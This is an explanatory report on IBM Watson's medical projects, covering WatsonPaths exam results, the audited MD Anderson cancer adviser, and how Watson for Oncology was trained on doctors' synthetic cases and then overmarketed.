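Each statement about the patient became a point in the diagram, and each answer from Watson added a line between two points, weighted by Watson's confidence in that answer. Software that recognised equivalent terms joined "Parkinson disease" to "Parkinson's disease", which connected the chain running forward from the symptoms to the one running back from the answer option. *WatsonPaths*, an earlier IBM report by Lally, Bagchi and colleagues (2014), gives the size of the complete diagram for this man as 333 points and 444 lines. A version meant for doctors and students could therefore show only part of it.

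**Computing belief.** The last step was to work out how strongly the whole diagram supported each option. The basic rule treated every line as an independent reason to believe the statement it pointed to. If two findings support a diagnosis with strengths a and b, the diagnosis fails to follow only if both reasons fail, so:

belief = 1 − (1 − a)(1 − b)

Suppose tremor supports Parkinson's disease with strength 0.8 and difficulty walking supports it with strength 0.4. The belief in Parkinson's disease is then 1 − (1 − 0.8) × (1 − 0.4) = 0.88. If a line of strength 0.9 leads from Parkinson's disease to a further conclusion, the belief in that conclusion is 0.88 × 0.9, or about 0.79. Real diagrams contained loops, so the software estimated the beliefs by random sampling instead of multiplying along each chain.

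The rule's weakness is the word "independent". Lally and colleagues gave the example of fever and Lyme disease. Lyme disease causes fever, and Watson may assign that link very high confidence, but fever has so many other causes that it is poor evidence of Lyme disease. The researchers wrote a version that reasoned from diseases to findings, which is closer to the direction of causation, but they detected no improvement. They suspected that errors elsewhere in the system were hiding the benefit.

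### The test on 500 exam questions

IBM tested WatsonPaths on practice questions for medical exams from two publishers, Exam Master and McGraw-Hill. Each question described a patient in a paragraph and offered about five possible answers. The team left out questions that needed an image. Of the 2,190 that remained, it used 1,000 for training and 690 for development, and kept 500 unseen for the final test. Independent annotators classified 156 of the 500 as diagnosis questions, which ask directly what disease the patient has.

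WatsonPaths was compared with two other systems. One was a simple search that retrieved 100 passages for each sentence of the question and chose the option that appeared in them most often. The other was the medical version of Watson on its own, given the whole case as a single question. The figures for the remaining 344 questions can be calculated from the published percentages.

| Share answered correctly | Simple search | Watson alone | WatsonPaths |
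|---|---|---|---|
| All 500 questions | 30.6% | 42.0% | 48.0% |
| 156 diagnosis questions | 41.0% | 53.8% | 64.1% |
| Other 344 questions | 26% | 37% | 41% |

Guessing would have scored about 19.8 percent. WatsonPaths got 240 questions right and Watson alone got 210, a statistically significant difference. Most of the remaining 344 questions require a diagnosis and then a further step, such as choosing the best treatment, and both systems did much worse on them.

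Breaking up the case helped most when a detail ruled out an otherwise likely diagnosis, or when the obvious diagnosis left a symptom unexplained. Watson alone did well when a single phrase pointed strongly to one disease. It treated every part of a question as possibly relevant, so irrelevant details could lower the right answer's score.

The Jeopardy! system, which had matched champions at trivia, correctly answered 71.1 percent of 3,508 unseen clues without being given any options. Its medical descendant got 42.0 percent on multiple-choice questions, and adding WatsonPaths did not raise its accuracy above half. The two sets of questions differ in difficulty, so the gap does not measure exactly how much harder medicine is. Current language models score far higher on medical exams.

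The exam was also easier than practice. One option was always correct, and WatsonPaths could use that fact in its calculation. Each question gave the examination findings and other facts that its writer had selected. Hospital records are longer and messier. Mike Barborak, an IBM engineer who worked on WatsonPaths, told IEEE Spectrum that giving Watson a record of hundreds of pages and asking what was wrong with the patient "wasn't a good question for Watson to answer".

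Lally and colleagues recalled a system for diagnosing abdominal pain, built in Leeds in the 1970s, that matched experienced doctors at its own hospital but did not adapt successfully to others. The test of WatsonPaths may have had a similar weakness, because its 500 exam questions were new to the system but came from the same publishers as the ones IBM had used to develop it.

### When an answer is worth giving

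A system that is wrong about half the time can still be useful if it withholds answers that are likely to be wrong, as the quiz system did. How confident it needs to be before answering depends on how serious a mistake would be.

Let p be the probability that the answer is right, B the benefit if it is right and L the harm if it is wrong. The expected value of answering is pB − (1 − p)L, and the value of saying nothing is zero. Answering is worthwhile when the first is greater than zero, which rearranges to:

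p > L / (L + B)

On an ordinary Jeopardy! clue, a right answer gains as much as a wrong one loses, so the confidence threshold for answering is 50 percent, ignoring what the other players might do. If a wrong answer does nine times as much harm as a right one does good, the threshold is 90 percent.

*IBM’s Watson Makes the Move From Answering Trivia Questions* (Popular Science, 2011) described an early IBM demonstration in which Watson's leading diagnosis changed from uveitis to Behçet's disease and then to Lyme disease as it received more facts about the patient, including that they lived in Connecticut. Its final confidence was 73 percent, which would have been ample in the quiz. For a patient, acting on that answer is justified only if a wrong diagnosis would do less than about 2.7 times as much harm as a correct one would do good. The article made a similar point about a confidence of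 80 percent, which is enough to risk money on but leaves a one in five chance of a wrong diagnosis.

The formula does not always give a higher threshold in medicine. Saying nothing has a value of zero only relative to what the doctor would have done alone, so B and L have to measure the difference the software makes. If it merely adds a possibility to a list, a wrong suggestion may take a minute of the doctor's time, while a right one may reveal a disease that nobody had considered. If the harm is a tenth of the benefit, any suggestion with a probability above about 9 percent is worth showing. IBM presented Watson as this kind of aid. Kohn's slides stated that it "does not make a diagnosis" and that it gives doctors information for their own decisions. The lower threshold is appropriate as long as doctors treat the output as a list of suggestions, but if they simply follow the top one, the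 higher threshold applies again.

Either way, the rule needs a reliable p, which was harder to obtain in medicine. For the subquestions in WatsonPaths, IBM had no archive comparable to the quiz's old clues with known answers, so it used 1,039 Doctor's Dilemma questions instead, then adjusted the result on the 1,000 exam cases. Lally and colleagues acknowledged that the match was imperfect, because a subquestion such as "What causes hypertension?" has many correct answers, while a Doctor's Dilemma question has one.

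The researchers tested the system's confidence with a score that rises when the answers it is surest of are the correct ones. WatsonPaths scored 67.5 percent on the full set, against 59.8 percent for Watson alone. But that score depends only on how the system ranks its answers. If it reported 99 percent for every answer it now rated at 70 percent, and kept the same order, its score would not change. The score therefore doesn't show whether answers marked 90 percent are right nine times in ten, which a doctor applying a 90 percent threshold needs to know.

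## The MD Anderson project

The MD Anderson Cancer Center in Houston, part of the University of Texas System, was one of the first hospitals to try Watson technology on its own patients' records. Between 2012 and 2016 it spent about $62 million on the Oncology Expert Advisor, a program it built with IBM to advise cancer doctors. Doctors tested the program in pilots, but the hospital never put it into clinical use.

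### What the hospital wanted

Lynda Chin, who headed the hospital's department of genomic medicine, took the idea to IBM after Watson's Jeopardy! win. The two sides signed their first contract in June 2012, and the work began with a payment of $2.4 million, according to The Medical Republic's *When it comes to medical care, the dreams of artificial intelligence*. Under the contract, IBM would build a pilot system to analyse the hospital's data and learn about patient outcomes. The first version would cover only lower-risk patients with myelodysplastic syndrome, a bone-marrow disorder that can turn into leukaemia. Chin ultimately wanted to raise the standard of cancer care worldwide.

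MD Anderson (2013) announced the project that October as part of its "mission to eradicate cancer". The Texas Tribune (2013) reported that it belonged to the Moon Shots Program, which the hospital's president, Ronald DePinho, had launched a year earlier to cut death rates in eight types of cancer. DePinho was Chin's husband.

The project team later described the design in *Applying Artificial Intelligence to Address the Knowledge Gaps in Cancer Care*. They modelled the software on a consultation between colleagues, so that a doctor in a community practice could get the kind of advice a specialist in Houston would give. It would summarise the patient's history, list suitable approved drugs and clinical trials, and advise on managing care.

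The leukaemia department was the first to try the system. Forbes' *IBM's Watson Now Tackles Clinical Trials At MD Anderson Cancer Center* described it as an adviser to doctors running trials of new drugs there. One of those doctors, assistant professor Koichi Takahashi, told The Washington Post in June 2015 that the system's ability to pull together a patient's history was "amazing", and added, "He beats me."

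### Twelve extensions and an end

MD Anderson extended its contract with IBM 12 times, according to CIO, a magazine for technology managers. Eight months in, the project added five more types of leukaemia, and two years after that it added lung cancer. The hospital also planned pilots at two other hospitals, but these never took place, according to a Forbes report quoted by Best Practice AI. In *More Trainwreck Thoughts*, Dinsmore offers a plausible guess that the other hospitals were unwilling to upload confidential patient records to a system that MD Anderson ran on IBM's cloud.

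IBM ended its support on 1 September 2016. According to *IBM Watson Lost MD Anderson, but Has Plenty of Momentum*, the agreement then in force between IBM and the hospital described the system as "not ready for human investigational or clinical use" and prohibited doctors from treating patients with it except to test it. DePinho told staff that the hospital had put the project on hold to develop a better plan for selling the product. The hospital then invited new bids and allowed IBM to apply. DePinho resigned soon after the audit became public, and CIO attributed his resignation to the fallout from the project.

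### What the auditors found

The University of Texas System's auditors reviewed the project in autumn 2016 and published their report on 31 January 2017. They put the cost at more than $62.1 million, according to Becker's Hospital Review's *MD Anderson may sever IBM Watson partnership*. The hospital paid for all of it, although technology companies often cover the cost of such projects, as Engadget's *Watson-based cancer project paused after running aground* (2017) noted.

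Sources differ slightly on how the money was split. Forbes, again quoted by Best Practice AI, gave $39.2 million for IBM and $21.2 million for the consultants PricewaterhouseCoopers (PwC), a total of $60.4 million. Ars Technica gave about $39 million for IBM and nearly $23 million for PwC, which adds up to almost all of the $62.1 million. IBM therefore received about 63 percent of the $62.1 million and PwC between 34 and 37 percent. *IBM Pitched Its Watson Supercomputer as a Revolution in Cancer Care*, an investigation by the health news site STAT that appeared in Scientific American, gave a rounder figure of $60 million for the same spending. If the total covers only the two firms' fees, it leaves out the time of the hospital's own doctors and technical staff, and the true cost was higher.

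Chin had hired PwC to write a business plan for the product, and the firm also worked on connecting it to the hospital's databases. PwC's first payment was less than $3 million.

The auditors' main findings concerned how the hospital awarded and paid for this work. Only one of the seven service agreements went through competitive bidding. The auditors examined six purchases made without competition, worth a total of $51.4 million. Two lacked the required formal justification and approval, and an unauthorized person had signed a change to another. Some fees fell just below the amount that required approval by the university's Board of Regents. The hospital also spent donations before receiving them, which left the project with an $11.59 million deficit.

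The auditors sampled ten invoices and found evidence of proper review and approval for only two. Three others had been discussed in emails, but there was no evidence that staff had followed the required procedure. For four more, staff remembered getting verbal approval to pay but had no documents to prove it. The last had no conclusive evidence of approval before payment. The auditors concluded that the hospital had paid some invoices in full whether or not the contractor had delivered the agreed work.

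Chin disputed this in Xconomy's *UT’s Lynda Chin Responds to Flap Over MD Anderson and Watson Project*. She acknowledged signing one change order by mistake but said the contractors had delivered, though not exactly what a contract written 18 months earlier had described. William McRaven, the university's chancellor, accepted that research goals shift but wrote that the hospital's records were too incomplete to show whether the contractors had met the revised goals. The missing records weaken both sides' claims about delivery.

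The auditors reviewed only contracts, purchasing and compliance. They warned readers not to treat the audit as an opinion on the system's scientific basis or capabilities, which an outside consultant was reviewing separately. The audit is therefore strong evidence of poor financial control but weak evidence about the software. Louisa Roberts of Watson Health was right to tell BioWorld that the audit "was not an assessment of the technology", though for the same reason IBM could not use it as proof that the technology worked.

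### Reading the records

Chin, who helped build the system, told STAT that the team's first big problem was the patient records, which were full of acronyms, shorthand and mistakes. Every doctor also wrote in a different style. She said getting a machine to read the records was "a lot harder than anyone thought". For example, "PD" in a cancer clinic usually means progressive disease, a cancer that is getting worse, but in a neurologist's letter about the same patient it could mean Parkinson's disease.

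The team's own results show where the software struggled. They measured it with the F1 score, which combines precision and recall:

F1 = 2 × precision × recall / (precision + recall)

The software scored between 90 and 96 percent on facts that do not depend on time, such as the diagnosis, but only 63 to 65 percent on facts that do, such as the sequence of a patient's treatments. If precision and recall were equal, a score of 64 percent would mean that the software missed 36 of every 100 facts and that 36 of every 100 it reported were wrong.

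That weakness matters in cancer care because the choice of the next drug often depends on which drugs the patient has already had, in what order, and why each was stopped. A note might say only that the doctor paused treatment for two weeks because of low blood counts, so the reader has to work out from other documents which treatment it was and when it resumed.

The other results were better. When the software listed approved treatments for a patient, its recall was 99.9 percent and its precision 88 percent, so it left out almost nothing suitable, but about 12 in every 100 of its suggestions were wrong. For clinical trials, both figures were about 97 or 98 percent. The team checked the software against reference answers it had worked out for roughly 1,000 past cases. The team concluded that the application was technically feasible, which is a fair reading, but did not test whether doctors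 who used it made better decisions or whether their patients did better.

Hospitals now have better software for reading records. Shryock (2025) reported in *Flatiron Health study shows AI can match human experts* that large language models extracted information about cancer progression about as accurately as trained human readers across 14 types of cancer. Flatiron sells cancer data, so it has an interest in the result. Still, the reading problem that took up so much of Chin's time was probably a limit of the software at the time.

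### Testing a treatment adviser

Chin also described the difficulty of showing that the system was safe, making it comply with regulations and fitting it into the daily work of doctors and nurses. Past records can show whether the software agrees with doctors' choices, but not what would have happened if a patient had received a different treatment. Testing it on current patients could answer that question, but would expose them to its mistakes.

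Rare mistakes are particularly hard to find. If the software gave dangerous advice in one case in 1,000, a test on 100 patients would miss the problem about 90 percent of the time (0.999¹⁰⁰ ≈ 0.90), and a test on 1,000 patients would miss it about 37 percent of the time. New drugs also require changes to the software, and each change could introduce new mistakes.

IBM's main evidence for the system was a claim of 90 percent accuracy in lung cancer, which IBM attributed to the audit. Oncology staff had told the auditors that an internal pilot came close to 90 percent, and that the system needed significant updating before anyone could test it further. The auditors did not measure its accuracy themselves. IBM told Forbes that the figure meant agreement with experts, so it does not show whether the software's proposals in the other 10 percent of cases were reasonable alternatives or harmful.

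### Why 10,000 patients were too few

Chin told STAT that the biggest obstacle, a "showstopper", was the small amount of patient data. The hospital wanted to discover which groups of patients respond to a drug and which suffer serious side effects. "You may have 10,000 patients for lung cancer," she said. "That is still not a very big number when you think about it."

The reason is that doctors don't treat lung cancer as one disease. The shares in this table are illustrative, not figures from MD Anderson.

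| Group | Share of the previous group | Patients left |
|---|---|---|
| All lung-cancer patients | | 10,000 |
| Non-small-cell cancer, the more common type | 85% | 8,500 |
| Cancer has spread to other organs | 40% | 3,400 |
| Tumour has one particular mutation | 5% | 170 |
| First treatment has failed | 50% | 85 |

If doctors split these 85 patients evenly between two drugs, about 42 would get each. If 30 percent responded to the first drug and 45 percent to the second, the margin of error on the 15-point difference would be about 20 points either way, too large to show which drug was better. Reducing the margin to 5 points would take about 700 patients on each drug. At the same proportions, that means starting with roughly 165,000 lung-cancer patients, far more than one hospital could supply.

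More patients would not have fully solved the problem either, because doctors don't choose drugs at random. If they give the gentler drug to frailer patients, for example, those patients may do worse whichever drug is better. Randomised trials avoid this by assigning treatments by chance.

Chin's argument is strong against the hope of discovering new treatment patterns in hospital records, but much weaker against the simpler aim of listing treatments that guidelines and trials already support, because that knowledge comes from published studies. Chin wanted a network of hospitals that would pool their records, but no such network existed. IBM later bought companies that held large collections of patient data.

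### The new record system

In 2016 MD Anderson replaced its electronic health record system, ClinicStation, with one from Epic. The leukaemia and lung-cancer pilots had both used ClinicStation, and nobody adapted the Oncology Expert Advisor to the new system. Staff told the auditors that testing could not resume until the Advisor was connected to Epic and its information on drugs and clinical trials was updated.

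The change stopped the testing, but it can't explain why the project had no usable product by then. The software had been in development for more than three years while the old system was still running, and the outside pilots had not happened either. The problem was also foreseeable, since hospitals plan such replacements well in advance.

### Management and technology

The purchasing violations, unreliable invoice approval and spending of donations before they arrived were management failures. They wasted money and made it impossible to determine later what the hospital had paid for, but they did not make the software worse at reading treatment histories. Even if Chin had put every contract out to tender, the team would still have had to deal with doctors' shorthand and too few patients.

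The dispute over technical oversight is harder to classify. Chin argued that this was a research project and didn't have to follow the hospital's rules for IT projects. She told Xconomy that the hospital's senior technology managers had attended her weekly meetings and could have objected. The auditors disagreed and thought the IT department should have overseen the work. The Epic problem supports the auditors, because connecting software to a new record system is the kind of work an IT department would have planned for. Expanding the project to new cancers while the first ones were still in testing was also a management decision, and each addition brought more technical work.

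Chin called the project "a success technically" and said that it could do what her team had designed it to do. IBM told Forbes that the hospital could probably have deployed it. That is hard to reconcile with IBM's agreement with the hospital, under which the system was not ready for clinical use. The evidence supports only the claim that the team built a working prototype, which was good at finding fixed facts and approved treatments but poor at reconstructing what had already happened to a patient.

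### Was this the same product that IBM sold?

IBM told STAT that Chin's work was separate from Watson for Oncology, which specialists at Memorial Sloan Kettering had validated before hospitals began to use it. The two were different products, and the MD Anderson project's failure does not show that Watson for Oncology gave bad advice. Watson for Oncology also avoided the shortage of patient data because its recommendations came from training by doctors in New York.

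But the two projects were less separate at the start than IBM suggested in its reply. According to The Medical Republic, one aim in the 2012 contract was to help IBM and the hospital understand how the project's data might feed into the cancer product IBM was developing with the insurer WellPoint.

IBM's reply also leaves Chin's other two problems unanswered. IBM said that Watson for Oncology could extract and summarise a lot of text from patient records, but conceded that a clinician had to check the result. At Jupiter Medical Center in Florida, which had not linked the software to its records, a nurse spent about 90 minutes a week typing in patients' details. IBM had not run a clinical trial of Watson for Oncology when STAT published its investigation.

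## How Watson for Oncology was trained

Watson for Oncology ranked treatments according to the preferences of a small group of doctors at Memorial Sloan Kettering. It did not compare earlier patients' outcomes or work out the best treatment by reading journals, although IBM's marketing suggested it did both. IBM and the hospital agreed on the project in 2012, and IBM began selling the product a few years later.

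### What the user saw

A doctor or nurse typed in the patient's details and clicked "Ask Watson". Within a minute the program listed possible treatments, marked green for recommended, orange for consideration or red for not recommended. Journal articles and drug information accompanied the options. *Real world study for the concordance between IBM Watson for Oncology*, a paper from a Beijing hospital, explains the labels. Green meant that strong evidence supported the treatment, orange that a doctor might reasonably choose it as an alternative, and red that there was a specific reason not to give it or strong evidence against it. If the software did not cover a patient's type of case, it gave the reason and no advice.

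In 2014 Zauderer, Gucalp and Epstein described a pilot in which six doctors from outside the development team tried the program. The doctors complained that entering about 20 facts per case, some of them irrelevant, took too long, and they wanted the software to import the data. In 2017 Andrew Seidman, a breast-cancer specialist who led much of the training, told a conference that Watson still did not extract all the details of a case from electronic records. Users needed five to seven minutes to enter them, according to The ASCO Post, a newspaper for cancer doctors.

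Typing in each case avoided the record-reading problem that had slowed the MD Anderson team, but it meant that a person had already interpreted the record before the software started. In an Indian study, two trained oncology fellows read each case and decided what to enter. Enrico Coiera, a professor of medical informatics, suggested in *Journal Review* (2018) that the fellows may have done the hard part and left the software an easier sorting task.

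### Where the ranking came from

For each cancer, specialists first decided which facts about a patient should affect treatment. For breast cancer there were 270, including the tumour's characteristics, earlier treatments, other illnesses and organ function, according to Suwanvecho, Suwanrusme and colleagues (2021), in *Comparison of an oncology clinical decision-support system’s recommendations with actual treatment decisions*. The doctors then supplied training cases and the treatments they preferred for each. Suwanvecho's group, which included IBM employees, called these cases the system's "ground truth", meaning that the software treated the doctors' choices as correct. IBM then fitted the software to the cases so that it could estimate what the same doctors would prefer for a new patient.

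Suppose the doctors marked a drug combination green for a fit 50-year-old with colon cancer and orange for an 80-year-old with nerve damage. The software would adjust until it reproduced both colours. For a 65-year-old with mild nerve damage who was not in the cases, it would estimate the colour from the cases most like hers.

In a 2017 investigation that appeared in Scientific American, STAT's reporters found that the training did not use patients' outcomes, such as whether they died or survived longer than similar patients. If the New York doctors preferred one drug but another kept patients alive longer, the software would keep recommending the first until a doctor changed the training.

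The articles came from a separate search, which the software ran after ranking the treatments. It looked for material that matched the patient and the treatments in a collection of journals, textbooks and guidelines, some of which the hospital's staff had selected. The results were background reading and did not affect the colours.

Copying specialists was a sensible design in some respects. A specialist who knows the trials can avoid the bias that makes hospital records a poor guide to which drug works better. Specialists can also fill gaps in the guidelines. In an early test on lung cancer, Bach, Zauderer and colleagues (2013) found in *Beyond Jeopardy!* that in 11 percent of cases the doctor had to deal with a dangerous secondary tumour before starting the treatment in the guideline. A general hospital without a lung-cancer specialist could benefit from this knowledge. But such a system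 can only spread its teachers' practice and has no way of discovering whether that practice is wrong.

### What the software learned and what people set by hand

IBM and the hospital described the technology mostly in short conference abstracts, and IBM kept the scoring algorithm confidential, as Kim, Woo and colleagues (2019) noted in *Early experience with Watson for oncology in Korean patients with colorectal cancer*. The published accounts still show at least roughly how the work was divided.

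| Part of the system | Where it came from |
|---|---|
| The patient details that count | Specialists chose them |
| The list of possible treatments | US guidelines and the hospital's own practice |
| The training cases and preferred treatments | Doctors wrote or selected them |
| The link between a patient's details and the ranking | Machine learning on the cases, with corrections by doctors and engineers |
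| The attached articles | Software searched for them, in a collection that people had partly selected |

There is decent evidence that Watson for Oncology relied partly on machine learning. Bach and colleagues trained their first models on 945 lung-cancer cases and reported that accuracy was improving. *Steps in developing Watson for Oncology, a decision support system* (Fu, Gucalp and colleagues, 2015) reported that machine learning had improved the choice of first treatments for metastatic breast cancer. Coiera found in the online appendix to the Indian study that the software turned each patient into a list of feature scores and passed the list to an unspecified machine-learning program.

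People then corrected the results. Seidman said that doctors and computer scientists ran cases together, and that when the software misfired, "we look under the hood" and make changes. He didn't explain whether they changed the cases, the model or some added rule, so it's unclear from the published accounts how much of a given recommendation came from the fitted model and how much from a correction. The review *Leveraging artificial intelligence to support surgical oncology multidisciplinary team decision-making* (2026) described the machine learning as "limited" and the knowledge base as curated by experts, which seems about right.

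In a 2017 investigation, STAT compared Watson for Oncology to the Mechanical Turk, an eighteenth-century chess machine with a human player hidden inside. The comparison is a little unfair, because no doctor in New York was choosing each patient's treatment, and the software had to generalise to patients its trainers had never described. It is fairer as a description of the software's medical judgement, which came from the doctors who trained it.

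### Bladder cancer, where the evidence is thin

In 2017, STAT reporters watched a session to train Watson on bladder cancer. Five IBM engineers sat across a table from a surgeon, a radiation specialist and a chemotherapy specialist. The doctors had to decide what Watson should recommend for patients whose cancer had persisted through six rounds of chemotherapy.

One option was to remove the bladder, but the surgeon, Tim Donahue, said the operation seldom cures such patients and in his experience does not help them live longer. Another option was more chemotherapy combined with radiation. Marisa Kollmeier, the radiation specialist, pointed out that there was not a randomised trial for every decision and that "you don't know if something should be in green without evidence".

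The doctors had to give the software an answer for each scenario. They had a large body of evidence for some, but for many others they had little, or the choice depended on what the patient wanted.

The colours could mislead, because a green label might rest on several large trials or on three doctors' best guess. A doctor could look at the attached articles for a clue, but the search would usually find something to attach, even when the label rested on opinion. Users would have learned much more from separate labels for "strong trial evidence" and "our specialists' opinion". The doctors who tried the 2014 pilot had already asked for more information on how the program scored and ranked treatments.

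Seidman defended the use of opinion, saying that the hospital followed trial evidence where it existed, and that where it didn't, "we have a very unapologetic bias" towards its own experience. Many patients are too old or too ill to qualify for trials, and doctors still have to decide how to treat them. But doctors elsewhere have experience too, and often reach different conclusions. The differences are greatest for treatments given after a first one has failed, as in the bladder-cancer session.

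### The taxane case

Taewoo Kang, a breast-cancer surgeon at Pusan National University Hospital in South Korea, told STAT that Watson repeatedly recommended a taxane, a type of chemotherapy drug, for patients whose cancer had not reached the lymph nodes. Kang normally used taxanes only when it had. The study Watson attached in support showed that the drug worked in patients whose cancer had reached the nodes.

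This could happen because the software ranked treatments without using the studies it cited for them. The recommendation came from the training, so presumably some New York doctors gave taxanes to patients like Kang's. The software then searched for articles on the treatment it had already ranked, and found a good study of taxanes in the same cancer but in patients unlike Kang's.

The advice may have been reasonable, since some oncologists do give taxanes to patients without lymph-node spread if the tumour looks aggressive. But Kang could not find out whether that was the reason for the recommendation. The attached study should have answered his question, but it made the advice look like a mistake because it applied to a different kind of patient. Watson gave no rationale, although IBM said on its blog that the software provided a ranked set of options "along with the rationale and supporting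 evidence".

### The work of keeping it current

By STAT's count, Watson for Oncology covered seven types of cancer in September 2017, after nearly six years of work. According to The ASCO Post's *How Watson for Oncology Is Advancing Personalized Patient Care*, John Kelly, the head of IBM Research, claimed that training it on a cancer now took about 30 days, down from six to nine months. By July 2018, IBM put the total at 13, so it had added about six cancers in under a year. That is roughly one every two months, slower than Kelly's figure but far faster than before.

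After training Watson on a cancer, the team had to keep updating it because treatment recommendations changed. Mark Kris, the hospital's lead trainer, told STAT that one conference presentation had changed the guidelines for every patient in the world with metastatic lung cancer within a week. "It's been a struggle to update, I'll be honest," he said. The team had to add the new literature and then new cases.

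Learning from cases made Watson for Oncology harder to update than a written guideline, where a hospital can change a single paragraph. A new first-choice drug can make the preferred treatment wrong in every training case it affects, so doctors have to review those cases before engineers refit and retest the software. Users in China reported updates every one to two months. Until the next update, the program would keep ranking treatments without accounting for the new research.

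### Invented patients

In June and July 2017, Andrew Norden, an oncologist and Watson Health's deputy chief health officer, gave two internal presentations about the product's problems. He left the company in August. A year later, STAT made portions of his slides public in *IBM's Watson supercomputer recommended 'unsafe and incorrect' cancer treatments, internal documents show* (2018).

Norden blamed much of the trouble on the training cases. They were "synthetic", meaning doctors at Memorial Sloan Kettering had made up the patients. One or two doctors had trained the system for each type of cancer. Among the eight cancers he listed, the number of cases ranged from 106 for ovarian to 635 for lung. Nobody had consulted a statistician about how many the software needed.

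These numbers are small even compared with what it took to test Watson on a single question. In *The first steps in the evaluation of a "black-box" decision support tool*, Dutch researchers (Keikes, Medlock and colleagues, 2018) checked its advice on whether to give chemotherapy after surgery for colon cancer that has not spread to other organs. They needed 190 invented patients to cover the combinations of facts that mattered, while the ovarian module was trained on 106 cases for every question it covered. Training needs fewer cases than an exhaustive test because a model can fill in between examples, but 106 cases still leave much to infer.

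Accounts of the switch to invented patients don't quite match. In 2013 The ASCO Post reported, in *IBM's Watson Goes Through Basic Training in Oncology*, that the hospital was teaching Watson from its own historical records. Of the 945 cases Bach and colleagues used that year, 525 came from real patients with their identities removed and 420 were "manufactured". The hospital told STAT that it had first used historical cases in 2014, while the product was still in development, and that IBM then decided synthetic ones were better. In autumn 2017 Seidman still described a mixture of real and made-up cases. The number of lung-cancer cases fell from 945 in 2013 to 635 in 2017, which fits the hospital's statement that IBM moved away from real records but doesn't prove it.

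The hospital gave two reasons for switching from historical cases to invented ones. Historical cases go out of date, because they show what doctors prescribed before the latest trials, and invented cases can include a wider range of treatments than the hospital's patients received. Both are good reasons if the aim is to copy what specialists would do today. Doctors can also write cases about rare combinations of illnesses that might appear in the records once in ten years.

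Another risk of training on invented patients is that real ones may not resemble them. A specialist making up a case will probably include only the facts that matter for the decision, while real patients can have kidney disease, missing test results or a treatment that somebody stopped for unclear reasons. Jonathan Chen, a medical informatics researcher at Stanford, told STAT that he would want evidence that the synthetic cases were representative. The hospital said IBM had designed the cases to represent groups of the hospital's actual patients, but neither published a comparison.

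### The bleeding patient

According to Norden's slides, IBM's medical specialists and customers had found "multiple examples of unsafe and incorrect treatment recommendations". In the example STAT described, Watson recommended chemotherapy with bevacizumab for a 65-year-old man with newly diagnosed lung cancer and severe bleeding. Bevacizumab's label carried a prominent warning that the drug can cause fatal bleeding and that doctors should not give it to patients who are bleeding seriously.

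The developers had known about this kind of danger for years. In Kris's 2012 demonstration, the early version dropped a drug from its top option after he entered that a fictional patient, Ms. Yamato, was coughing up blood. STAT's report doesn't explain why the later version failed, but small test sets would have made such errors easy to miss. *Assessing The Performance Of Watson For Oncology, A Decision Support System* (Kris, Gucalp and colleagues, 2015) tested the lung-cancer advice on 20 real cases. If 2 percent of patients have serious bleeding, a test of that size would include none of them about two-thirds of the time (0.98²⁰ ≈ 0.67).

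Norden also wrote that the hospital's treatments sometimes departed from the main US guidelines and reflected an "unconventional interpretation of evidence". These departures probably varied a lot between cancers. In the Dutch test, Watson never suggested chemotherapy that the US colon-cancer guideline ruled out.

Some customers were scathing. A doctor at the Jupiter hospital in Florida told IBM that the hospital had bought the product for marketing and could not use it for most cases. Norden, an executive who was trying to fix the product, thought IBM's published studies, which mostly measured agreement with doctors, were "designed in a way that makes negative findings unlikely". But he also warned that a rigorous study would be risky now that the product was on sale, because a bad result could embarrass the company and damage the business.

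IBM told Fortune (2018) that the report was "not an accurate or timely representation". It said that 230 hospitals were using its oncology and genomics products, and that its 11 software releases in the past year had added national guidelines for several cancers. Those releases may well have improved the advice. The new guidelines also look like a step towards Norden's proposal to base recommendations on standard guidelines and mark the hospital's own preferences separately. But IBM's statement did not address the number of training cases or the fact that doctors had invented them.

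Memorial Sloan Kettering said it believed the bevacizumab recommendation came up during IBM's testing and that no real patient had received it. It added that the software supplements a doctor's judgement and does not replace it.

There is no evidence that the software harmed anyone. Fortune reported that no patients were harmed, but STAT had written only that the documents did not mention any harm. Any experienced oncologist would have rejected bevacizumab for a man who was bleeding badly. Hospitals without oncologists had the most to gain from good advice, but they were also the least likely to notice a dangerous recommendation. In its 2017 investigation, STAT described one such hospital in Mongolia, where doctors followed Watson's suggestions nearly 100 percent of the time.

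### What IBM told its customers

The problem was what IBM told people about the data, not any secrecy about the hospital's role. IBM's press releases celebrated Memorial Sloan Kettering as Watson's trainer, and Seidman spoke openly about made-up cases and bias.

In February 2017 IBM claimed on its website that the product compared patients with "thousands of historical cases". According to Norden's figures from that July, the total for eight cancers was at most about 4,550, so there may have been thousands of cases, but they were invented. In spring 2018, well after Norden's presentations had circulated among Watson Health's management, Kelly told an IBM audience that Watson had taken in all of the hospital's data, including its "historic patients and results". If he meant Watson for Oncology, he was wrong, because its training at the time used invented patients and no results.

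Deborah DiSanzo, who ran Watson Health, told STAT that "the bias is taken out by the sheer amount of data we have". More data could not have removed the bias, because the ranking came from the doctors' preferences and the millions of articles didn't affect it. IBM later said she had been talking about Watson in general. A sales representative also claimed that the product could find "even new approaches" to cancer care, but a system trained to repeat doctors' choices could do that only by accident.

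Some of the exaggeration may have come from confusing products that shared a name. Watson for Genomics did search the literature for treatments that specialists had missed, and the Jeopardy! system found its answers in millions of pages of text. A customer who had seen Watson on television would naturally assume that the cancer product worked the same way.

Several customers assumed that Watson drew on medical experience from around the world. K. Adam Lee, a chest surgeon at Jupiter, said the hospital told patients that Watson was "a worldwide consultation". Robert Garrett, the chief executive of a New Jersey hospital group that used a version of the product, believed its database held the treatments that had worked best for colon cancer worldwide. Nigam Shah, a professor of biomedical data science at Stanford, told STAT it was misleading even to say that Watson gave the consensus of Memorial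 Sloan Kettering, because the consensus came from a small subset of the hospital's doctors.

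## Whether Watson was symbolic AI

Writers on AI have disagreed about whether the Jeopardy! system was symbolic. According to TechTarget's *Neuro-symbolic AI emerges as powerful new approach*, Watson used symbolic reasoning to beat Jennings and Rutter, and neural networks have since eclipsed that technology. Digital Trends' *Neuro-symbolic A.I. is the future of artificial intelligence* called Watson primarily a machine-learning system because IBM had trained it on masses of data instead of relying on rules derived by people.

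People probably call Watson symbolic because they divide all AI into symbolic systems and deep learning, which uses neural networks with many layers. The quiz system had symbolic parts, but a learned final stage made the decisions. That stage used logistic regression, a statistical method much older than deep learning, which fits neither category. Watson for Oncology was mainly a model fitted to examples, but a small group of doctors supplied the judgements in those examples.

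### The quiz system

DeepQA used symbolic and statistical methods side by side at almost every step.

| Task | Symbolic methods | Statistical methods |
|---|---|---|
| Reading the clue | Parsers, logical forms, named relations | Classifiers that helped decide whether to split a clue |
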